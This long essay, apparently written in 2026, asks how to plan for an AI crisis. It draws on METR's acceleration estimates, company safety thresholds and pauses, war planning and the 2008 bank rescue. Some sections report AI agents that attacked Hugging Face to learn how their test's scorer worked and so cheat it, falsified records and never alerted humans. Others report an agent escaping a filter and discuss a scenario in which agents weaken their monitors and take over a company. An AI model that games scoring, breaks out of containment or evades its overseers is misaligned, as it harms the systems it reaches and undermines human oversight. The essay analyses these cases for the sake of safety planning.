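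Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure. Staff from the non-profit had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and were very uncertain about that too.

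The answer depends heavily on which models one counts. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 a little earlier, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's ability to include new models that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes every developer's models.

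The choice of tests also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares Anthropic's index of capabilities with a similar one from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

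Researchers' own estimates differ even more. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed differs from the company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. A group that had agreed to act "when AI doubles the pace of research" could have found a figure that autumn to support either acting or waiting.

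### A threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic has a written threshold for this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, defines a doubling in the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the company would have made in two at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. The company can change the definition, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy.

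In the same report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's staff, who had seen the private version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. The danger is no different at 1.97 than at 2. A threshold has to be set somewhere, but when the measurement is this uncertain, whoever judges whether it has been crossed has a good deal of freedom.

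Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, in an amended filing for its forthcoming sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot, traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. In the third version it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

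Allowing for expectations is sensible because benchmark scores are a lagging indicator. By the time they rise, the research behind them is months old. METR (2026) had complained in May that Anthropic's February report relied on a small and badly presented staff survey, and had asked for more leading indicators. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for its future models.

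Anthropic's choice of a prospectus also matters. A prospectus has to mention anything that might affect the share price, and its readers may well regard faster progress as good news. The company's shares began trading later that month in a record-breaking debut.

### Who could raise the alarm?

In a 2021 online discussion, one person preparing for crunch time asked who would declare its start, in what circumstances, how far ahead, and whether there should be several levels. Without answers, people might waste much of the available time arguing about whether to start. The commenter also worried that a declaration would attract unwanted attention.

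Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who has since joined METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she doesn't think benchmarks can provide a useful alarm, because models reach the top score on each test before anyone believes that the score proves danger. She called observed productivity, such as a company finding that it makes discoveries faster than before, "a very late but also very clear signal". She would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have released a product, and to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews.

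Cotra thinks the evidence has to be public so that it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. Her example is Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024. Many Democrats already had private doubts about Biden's age, but after millions had watched the debate, they could raise those doubts openly, and he withdrew from the presidential race within four weeks. A confidential report to a few officials could hardly have had the same effect. For AI, rumours among engineers in San Francisco don't persuade ministers in London or Brussels. Cotra would particularly like well-known sceptics to examine the data and say publicly that they had changed their minds.

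Companies have reasons to withhold the evidence, because rivals will try to copy any fast progress they report, and investors may be discouraged by reports of slow progress. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a real difficulty for Cotra's argument, even if it also suits Anthropic.

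Cotra doubts that a government office of ten or even fifty people could interpret the evidence quickly, be confident enough to sound the alarm, and get people to listen. METR's visit suggests that she may be too pessimistic about interpretation. Bot Mutiny puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and its members reached a view in eleven weeks. But Anthropic's specialists helped them a lot, and their understanding of what might slow progress down changed several times.

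The visit supports her doubt about whether people would listen. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's word for much of it. When the report appeared, Cotra said that Anthropic's threshold already looked crossed, but sceptics had little new data to examine.

A small office could still do some things that don't require public agreement. South Korean officials called test manufacturers to a meeting at a railway station without a national debate. An office with the legal power to demand company records could read the unredacted evidence and check whether METR had described it fairly. It probably could not, on its own, persuade several companies to give up months of progress.

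### Which pauses followed a trigger?

The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are their closest equivalent to alert levels. OpenAI ranks a model's dangerous abilities by level, and Critical is the highest. Under the framework it published in 2025, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

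Companies stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026, but only some of these decisions followed a rule that already existed.

| Date | What the company held back | What came before | Trigger set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Mostly |
| August | OpenAI's training of its latest models for release, for two weeks | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | No |
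| Late September | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot | No |
| November | The start of training for Anthropic's next model, by at least six weeks | Anthropic met its research threshold | No |
| From 30 November | Use of each new advanced Anthropic model to build its successors, for 14 days | Anthropic has a new advanced model | Yes |

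OpenAI improvised its September pause. The company attributed it to the agent that escaped its filter on 20 September, but the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, so outsiders could not tell exactly what had triggered the pause or what would end it. Still, the company stopped quickly without a rule that required it to, as a military commander is expected to halt an attack when something looks wrong.

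An improvised pause depends on whether the people in charge will accept its drawbacks, and a rule is supposed to remove that uncertainty. Anthropic had such a rule until February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company has since argued that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who was ahead. So when Anthropic met its research threshold in November, its policy still included the threshold but no longer required a pause. The policy now provides for closer recording of AI development work, more security research and further reports.

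Anthropic then did more than its policy required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, and denied that any incident had caused the delay. He also announced the 14-day wait. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he had recommended 60 to 90 days. A company that sets its own trigger, and bears the consequences each time it acts on it, will tend to choose one that disrupts its work little.

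The 14-day rule has one great advantage over the research threshold: Anthropic will almost certainly know when it has a new model, without anyone having to estimate a growth rate.

### Too early or too late

A trigger can be set to go off too early. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a new influenza a pandemic, based on how far the virus had spread and not how ill it made people. The declaration activated some governments' vaccine contracts. The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and several countries had far more vaccine than they could use. A false alarm about AI would do harm too. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months separate the leading American companies.

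Being late is probably the greater danger with AI, because waiting does more harm when progress is faster. Suppose Anthropic did cross its threshold on 15 July. It declared this on 10 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, it would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time. Cotra imagines a warning of perhaps six to eighteen months in which companies could turn their AI systems from building better AI to protecting people against it. If the warning were twelve months, a four-month delay would use up a third of it.

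Even people who follow the subject closely were slow to see the change. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's findings, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

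The War Book had a precautionary stage for this problem, with measures minor enough to take before anyone was sure. Similarly, when an AI company's estimate of the speed-up reached 1.5, it might test its contact lists, brief officials and give outside evaluators more access, but save a pause in training for a higher figure. Anthropic's estimate was already at least 1.5 in September, according to thezvi, so such a rule would have taken effect about seven weeks before the company declared its threshold met.

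Groups outside the companies can also set their own triggers, so that they can act without everyone agreeing that crunch time has begun. A policy organization could decide to start on its checklist when any leading company declares a research threshold met, or when METR estimates that progress has doubled. Someone on staff would have to watch for this, and it would help to name that person, because the next declaration may also be a paragraph in a document written for investors.

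## Does it matter that there may be no enemy?

An enemy makes it obvious that a war has begun. An enemy also makes planning harder by reacting to the plan and so breaking it, but easier by giving the planners somebody definite to study and a reason to work together. An AI crisis might have an opponent who has only one of these two effects on planning, or no opponent at all.

Soldiers mostly complain that the enemy reacts to their plans. France spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, and in 1940 the Germans sent their main attack through the Ardennes forest, beyond the strongest forts. Floods aren't planned around the dykes, so if engineers raise a dyke at its weakest spot, the work will still be useful next year.

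The ways an enemy can help planners get less attention. Between the world wars, American naval officers repeatedly played out a war against Japan at the Naval War College. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, said afterwards that nothing in it had surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. That was an exaggeration, given the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the officers had known for years which ocean they would cross and roughly what ships they would meet. An enemy can also unite people who distrust each other. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within weeks of the German invasion in June 1941, and fell out soon after Germany lost.

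Without an enemy, written plans should last longer because nobody is trying to defeat them. But planning may teach people less, since they have no obvious subject to study, and it will be harder to get others to join in. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the crisis is an accident, a contest between rivals, or a conflict with an AI system.

### If the crisis is an accident

A plan for an accident fails because its writers didn't know something. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside their test environments. That sounds like an engineering problem, as was much of what went wrong in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

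The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes what happened next. The test makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, which nobody had designed to separate its users. About 1,200 agents left messages for one another there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

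Someone looking for these faults could have found each of them, and once OpenAI has fixed them they should mostly stay fixed. Written plans work best against faults like these. When an airliner crashes, investigators publish the cause, airlines change their checklists, and pilots still follow the new versions decades later.

Aviation has independent investigators, though, and AI mostly does not. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, looked at one week of July, and let the company remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied that investigators who depend on a company for their next invitation are not independent. One wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that American air crash investigators have.

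Accidents don't explain everything that happened in July. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Unlike an accidental fault, an agent can look for another way out after the first is blocked.

### Rivals who are also partners

Companies and governments react much as enemies do. Suppose a company publishes a plan to stop training for three months if its model becomes too dangerous. A competitor who reads it can prepare to use the pause to get ahead and win over the company's customers. Knowing this, the company may drop its plan when it is supposed to pause.

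But the company also needs that competitor. It may want the competitor to warn it if the competitor's agents get into its computers, and it would much rather they both stopped training at the same time. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, called such situations mixed-motive games. They occur in war too. Lindsay notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that even in the world wars, combatants coordinated with each other and sometimes cooperated outright. In 1943, for example, Britain and Germany exchanged badly wounded prisoners through neutral Sweden.

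Rivals can make a written plan more useful, because a plan can be an offer. For example, a company might announce that it will stop for three months if two named competitors do the same and let inspectors check. Unlike a plan of attack, which is of little use once the enemy has read it, this offer can only work if the competitors know about it.

Rivals are also easy to study, because AI companies publish their safety rules and their staff change jobs and keep in touch with old colleagues. But rivals lack the shared purpose that a common enemy provides. They may agree that AI could be dangerous while each believes the danger is smaller if it is in the lead.

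### If the AI is the opponent

Some people expect the AI itself to be the enemy. One online essay argues that a war between people and artificial general intelligence would not look like a war, because the AI would make slow, hidden moves and people would not agree that anything was happening until it was too late. On this view, the contest has already begun, and people have an unknown number of moves left before the AI can respond. The essay's suggestions include computer chips that stop working after a set amount of calculation until somebody enters a key, and a treaty requiring every manufacturer to use them. None of these moves can rely on secrecy, since a future AI could probably read about them.

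The essay also recommends that once such an AI exists, people should do only what they decided on beforehand, because the AI could trick or threaten them into bad new decisions. This is the opposite of Eisenhower's advice to the reservists, which was to throw out the old plans and think again.

Ulysses used the same reasoning when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. But he knew what the Sirens would do and roughly how long the danger would last. People writing rules now for an AI that nobody has built know neither, and they can't correct their mistakes if they forbid all later changes. A sensible compromise would be to settle in advance only the few decisions that manipulation would affect most, and leave the rest open. For instance, companies could agree that nobody may remove a safeguard without the consent of people in two other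 organizations.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three July investigators, made a stronger case soon after the report came out. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. She thinks that by early 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of it, and by then governments might depend on its systems.

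Her "50%" is an impression, not a measurement, and several later steps in the story have never happened. She also says the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she worries that they easily could have been if they had concentrated on fooling people.

### What the July agents were after

The agents' own written reasoning is the best evidence about whether they behaved like enemies. It may not be a full account of their motives, but the investigators had about 1,300 records of it, most of them very long.

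The agents' attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to fool the scorer, the automatic system that marks the test. Many people, Cotra included, had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got the flag and fail them for cheating. The investigators found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

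The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and it was sometimes biased towards the agents whose records it was reading. The counts are therefore rough, but only a large error would overturn the finding that most of the 100 agents showed an interest in the scorer.

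The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about deceiving people. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds. But a search of all the records found at most six agents that considered telling a human about the wrongdoing, and none did.

An enemy normally wants the other side to lose. There is little evidence in the July records that the agents wanted this, but when Hugging Face's defences blocked one route, the agents looked for another. Their motives would hardly matter to an engineer trying to follow a written security plan that night, because such reactions are enough to make a plan fail, even without an enemy's intent.

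The purpose matters more for what people can do beforehand. OpenAI can take the impossible tasks out of a test, but planners have no such simple way to remove an army's reason for fighting. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks companies to find out what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training produced them. This would give planners something definite to study, as the naval officers had with Japan. They could even learn more, because they can run the same model again with one condition changed. That was not possible in this case because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so investigators could not question it.

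One reader of Cotra's article suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that "rogue agency" was the wrong description. Cotra could accept that account of what happened in July, but the two would still disagree about whether more capable agents, trying just as hard, will start to treat their human supervisors as another obstacle.

### How armies plan without a named enemy

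Armies have also had to plan without knowing whom they would fight. During the Cold War, American planners could plan mostly against the Soviet Union. By 2001 the Pentagon was adopting a method called capabilities-based planning. Paul Davis of RAND describes it in detail in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), and defines it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. The older practice was to choose one opponent and one detailed scenario, and build forces to win it.

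One of Davis's examples is stopping an invading army from the air before it has advanced 100 kilometres. The result depends on how fast the army moves, how many of its armoured vehicles the defenders must destroy to halt it, and how long its air defences keep the defenders' aircraft away. Suppose the army moves 35 kilometres a day, halts after losing 1,000 vehicles, and can keep the aircraft away for one day. The defenders have 200 aircraft, each of which can destroy four vehicles a day. Leaving out reinforcements, which Davis includes, the defenders wait one day and attack for one and a quarter, and the army advances about 80 kilometres.

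| Invader | Speed (km a day) | Vehicles to destroy | Days before aircraft can attack | Distance he gets (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected one | 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 |
| Faster | 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 160 |
| Larger | 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Better air defences | 35 | 1,000 | 5 | 220 |
| All of these | 70 | 3,000 | 5 | 610 |

The defenders meet the goal against the expected invader, at 80 kilometres, but miss it in every other row. A planner who studied only that invader would conclude that they already had enough. The delay makes the largest single difference. Against the invader with better air defences, 100 more aircraft would cut the distance only from about 220 kilometres to 200, while getting past those defences in one day would cut it to 80. That skill would be useful against almost any country, and the planner can see this without naming one.

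Capabilities-based planning still considers possible enemies. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) says that the fault in the older analysis lay more in its reliance on single scenarios than in its use of threats. A weakness of capabilities-based planning is that a planner with no particular opponent can justify buying almost anything. Davis's answer is a fixed budget, which makes planners compare what the next billion dollars would achieve in different places.

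AI planners could vary the conditions of a crisis in the same way, by changing how fast the system acts, how many copies of it are running, and how long it takes anyone to notice. The time it takes to notice may be the equivalent of Davis's delay. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days later. Training its engineers to shut down every agent in ten minutes instead of an hour would have made almost no difference.

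Noticing a crisis sooner would help whether it was an accident, a dispute between rivals or an AI working against its operators. In the last case, the operators would also need records that the AI could not change. At least 96 of the July records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though as far as the investigators could see, these were all small and obvious tests.

### Institutions that keep working

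Another difference from war is the setting in which people carry out their plans. Lindsay, a political scientist writing about military automation during the first excitement over ChatGPT, argued that AI succeeds in business because businesses have stable institutions, including courts, technical standards, and agreed ways of collecting data and settling disputes. War breaks out where such institutions are weak, and each side has good reason to do what the other doesn't expect. He therefore thought AI would be most useful to armies in the work most like that of peacetime, such as supply and administration.

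His strongest support comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its missiles on the day of battle. A computer program is a written plan that a machine follows exactly. Armed forces had usually repaired such plans when they failed, and Parnas recalled the Navy flying programmers out to its ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

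Some of Lindsay's article has aged badly. He called artificial general intelligence science fiction, and he thought judgement would remain a human task, which is harder to believe after 1,200 agents divided up work and argued about ethics. But his point about institutions applies to people's plans as well as to software. A plan works better when the people named in it are still available, the phones work, and signed contracts still hold.

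An AI crisis would probably leave much of this in place, at least at first. Suppose an AI company and a cloud provider sign an agreement in the spring that lets the provider cut off a misbehaving system without a court order. If the crisis comes in the autumn, the provider's lawyers can rely on that agreement. Agreements are therefore worth writing down even if the rest of the plan turns out wrong. Institutions can be slow, and the company might still challenge the provider in court, but they would be arguing over a text that both had accepted.

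This advantage is weaker if the AI is the opponent. Lindsay argues that strong institutions make open war less likely but give people more to infiltrate and manipulate from within. In Cotra's scenario, AI agents would do this by taking over a company whose staff still came to work and approved the budget. Working phones and valid contracts would then give people false reassurance.

### Should AI plans be secret?

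Armies hide their plans because the enemy would react to them. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying papers that described the coming invasion came down in Belgium. The Germans later moved their main attack, partly for that reason, and the captured papers did the Allies little good.

If an AI crisis is an accident, there is little reason for this kind of secrecy. In that case, the safety researchers who wanted companies to publish their plans, with the secrets removed, were right. Publication would also let the people expected to carry out a plan learn their roles. Promises to rivals have to be public, or at least known to those rivals.

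An AI opponent is the hard case. The July agents read a public paper about their test and changed their behaviour because of it, so a more capable system might do the same with a company's published safety plan. Keeping the plan on the company's own computers may not prevent this, because agents later broke into parts of OpenAI's systems.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and code designers have long worked on that assumption. Similarly, an AI company could announce that people will examine a random sample of its agents' work every week, and keep secret only how it chooses the sample. Britain takes a similar approach with its nuclear weapons, telling everyone that it always has a missile submarine at sea but hiding where the submarine is.

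### Talking as if there were a war

Planners who speak of a war with AI, or an AI war with China, may also help bring about what they fear. Lindsay thinks stories about robot wars make it easy to "securitize" AI, meaning to treat it as a threat so grave that people stop asking ordinary questions about cost and evidence. He says earlier talk of "cyber war" led to large spending on computer security in the same way.

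Another government may also see the planning as a threat. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officers seem to have suspected that it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. Davis recommends describing some scenarios in general terms, partly to avoid "painting other countries as potential threats". A tabletop exercise about AI agents breaking into a power grid teaches much the same lessons if it doesn't name the country they come from, and officials from Washington and Beijing could then attend it together.

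Some people worry that AI models will learn to act as enemies from reading about AI enemies. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought this effect was far too small to matter compared with any decision a researcher at a leading company makes. Another suggested training a model on the July report, once with praise for an agent that had refused to join the attack and once without, to see whether the two versions behave differently. That experiment would be worth running, but until someone does, the worry is a weak reason not to publish plans.

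## Are written plans worthless when the crisis is political?

Soldiers can do something else when a battle plan fails. In a political crisis, the response is often a text, such as a law, an executive order or an agreement between governments. Legislators need wording to vote on, and if they have a week to act, they will mostly use wording that somebody wrote earlier. Discarding old plans may therefore be worse advice for a finance minister than for a general.

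### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s to study how new policies come about. In a 1984 book, he argued that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly apart from one another. Officials notice a problem because of a disaster or alarming figures. Specialists work on proposals for years, often without that problem in mind, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A major policy change becomes possible when someone can attach a proposal to a problem at a moment when politicians want to act. Kingdon called that moment a policy window.

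Policy windows close quickly. The public loses interest, the official who cared moves to another post, or legislators pass something small and feel they have dealt with the matter. One person Kingdon interviewed compared people who want change to surfers, who have to be ready to paddle when the big wave comes.

On this account, a proposal can succeed in a crisis its authors never foresaw. That makes written plans more useful than Eisenhower suggested, but it also means politicians may adopt one that fits the crisis badly.

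### The "Break the Glass" memo

The American bank rescue of 2008 is a good test because its planners have described the plan and what became of it. Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in July 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial crisis, though nobody there thought one was close. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two of his officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo on what to do if banks across the country ran short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took them to discuss it with Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve in April. They had named the memo after the fire alarms kept behind glass for emergencies.

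As Swagel (2009) recalls in *The Financial Crisis*, the memo went through more than a dozen versions and offered four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The officials had a $500 billion fund in mind.

All four options needed a new law, and the Treasury did not ask for one. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018), Jester, Nason and Norton, three other officials who worked on the rescue, remember worrying that a refusal by Congress might cause the collapse they were trying to prevent. Swagel thought Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that disaster was imminent, and that by then it could be too late.

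The window opened in September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the government had to rescue the insurer AIG. Treasury staff went back to the options in the memo, and on 20 September they sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day. The House passed an amended version four days later.

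Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked the idea of the government owning banks, but the plan was too slow. The banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans that investors trade), and the Treasury could not expect to hold even a small trial auction before December. Officials also estimated that a dollar invested in a bank would support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets would buy only a dollar's worth. They switched to buying stakes in banks, and on 13 October, ten days after the law passed, the nine largest banks agreed to sell the government shares.

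| Option in the memo | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Buy bad mortgage assets | Paulson asked Congress for money to do this, then cancelled it in November before the first auction |
| Insure the assets | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve used this for some assets of Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy stakes in banks | This became the main programme, with $250 billion set aside |
| Refinance risky mortgages | The Treasury kept its money for the banks, and the next administration started a different scheme for homeowners in March 2009 |

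Officials kept the list of options and the idea that the Treasury should lead with a fund of several hundred billion dollars, but they replaced the details. Staff had planned for the government to match whatever private investors put into a bank. By October there were hardly any private investors to match, so officials wrote new terms in four days. The claim that plans are worthless is therefore true of those details but not of the options.

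The Treasury could change course only because the law allowed it. The law let it buy mortgages, and also any other financial instrument if the secretary decided, after consulting Bernanke, that financial stability required it. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad powers because they doubted that buying assets would be enough. People who know their plan may be wrong can write that flexibility into the law before the vote.

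The broad wording also let the Treasury avoid an argument it would have lost. Swagel says that a proposal to buy stakes in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House. He insists that the Treasury sincerely meant to buy assets and changed its mind when markets got worse. But according to Jester and colleagues, Paulson told President Bush while the bill was still in Congress that buying stakes would probably be necessary. Members were voting on a rescue that its sponsors already expected to use differently from how they had publicly described it.

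All of these witnesses are defending their own work, as Swagel admits. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress created to oversee the rescue, was still asking in April 2009 what the Treasury's strategy was. In October 2008 the government also guaranteed new bank debt, which was not among the memo's four options. Swagel cites research finding that these guarantees accounted for most of the benefit to the financial industry. It is also impossible to separate the memo's contribution from that of its authors, who were still at the Treasury when the crisis came. One of them, Kashkari, went on to run the rescue. A successor who had only the memo would probably have got less out of it.

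### The laws after 11 September 2001

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress moved so fast partly because much of the text was familiar. The Justice Department had sought some of the surveillance powers in the 1990s without success, and senators had already prepared rules against laundering foreign money through American banks.

Some of this worked well. The act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share what they knew, which they had failed to do before the attacks. American banks still check foreign customers under its money-laundering rules.

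Section 215 is the best-known example of what went wrong. It widened the FBI's power to demand business records for terrorism investigations, and the government later used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of the collection in 2013. An official privacy board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the collection, and Congress ended the programme that year.

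Section 215 was worded broadly, like the clause that saved the bank rescue. In 2008 broad wording let officials replace a failing method with a better one while the markets and the press could see what they were doing. After 2001 it let officials secretly do something Congress had not clearly approved. Broad wording seems to be safe only when outsiders can see how officials use it. Congress had also set several of the powers, including Section 215, to expire at the end of 2005, but it then renewed most of them.

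The Department of Homeland Security came from an earlier proposal. Early in 2001, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had recommended a homeland security agency with FEMA at its centre. Congress adopted the idea on a scale the commission had not worked out, merging 22 agencies into a much larger department that put fighting terrorism first. FEMA lost influence and money there, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was poor. Many people blamed the merger, and Congress gave FEMA back some of its old responsibilities the following year.

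### Who is ready when the shock comes?

The war in Iraq is a more worrying case because the response had so little to do with the event, the September 11 attacks. In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buck (2025) uses the war to argue that a shock gives power to a faction that was already there. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had been calling for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein's government since 1997. Bush had campaigned against nation-building, and his advisers disagreed with one another. After the attacks, the people who had wanted an invasion found it much easier to argue for one, though Iraq had not been involved.

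Buck thinks an AI disaster could work the same way. For example, a terrorist's misuse of AI might strengthen people mainly worried about AI systems taking over, and the policies they pushed through might be bad or badly carried out. One commenter saw a small example in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with relatively few chips. There were good arguments that this made American restrictions on chip sales more important, but the commenter thought the episode had probably helped opponents of the restrictions.

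Buck says he is no expert on the war, and another commenter objected that he had left out oil. If the administration wanted to invade mainly for oil, preparation mattered less than he thinks. His argument about factions is still plausible, because the timing needs explaining whatever the motive was. However, one war is weak evidence for a general rule.

The supporters of the invasion were also ready in a limited sense. They had an aim, allies in high office and a case to make, but no good plan for governing Iraq afterwards. The State Department did have one, or at least the material for one. In 2002 its Future of Iraq project brought together Iraqi exiles and American officials to study everything from electricity to the courts. The Pentagon, which ran the occupation, largely ignored the results. Dismissing most of the Iraqi army was one of the occupation's early mistakes. Even a good plan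 can go unused if the department that wrote it is not the one in charge.

People who write plans for a political crisis could reduce the danger by stating when not to use them. For instance, Paulson's staff could have noted on the memo that auctions would not help if the banks needed money within a month.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published Plan A, a long scenario describing how it would like governments to handle AI. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The "February 2020" checklists cover what an organization's own staff should do, whereas Plan A is for governments to adopt.

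The crisis it imagines comes in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming AI systems convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. A wise president then proposes joint regulation to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two countries could do this without trusting each other:

- They control where all newly made AI chips go.
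- They trace the existing chips, of which the team thinks they could find 98.5 per cent.
- They move the chips into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect.

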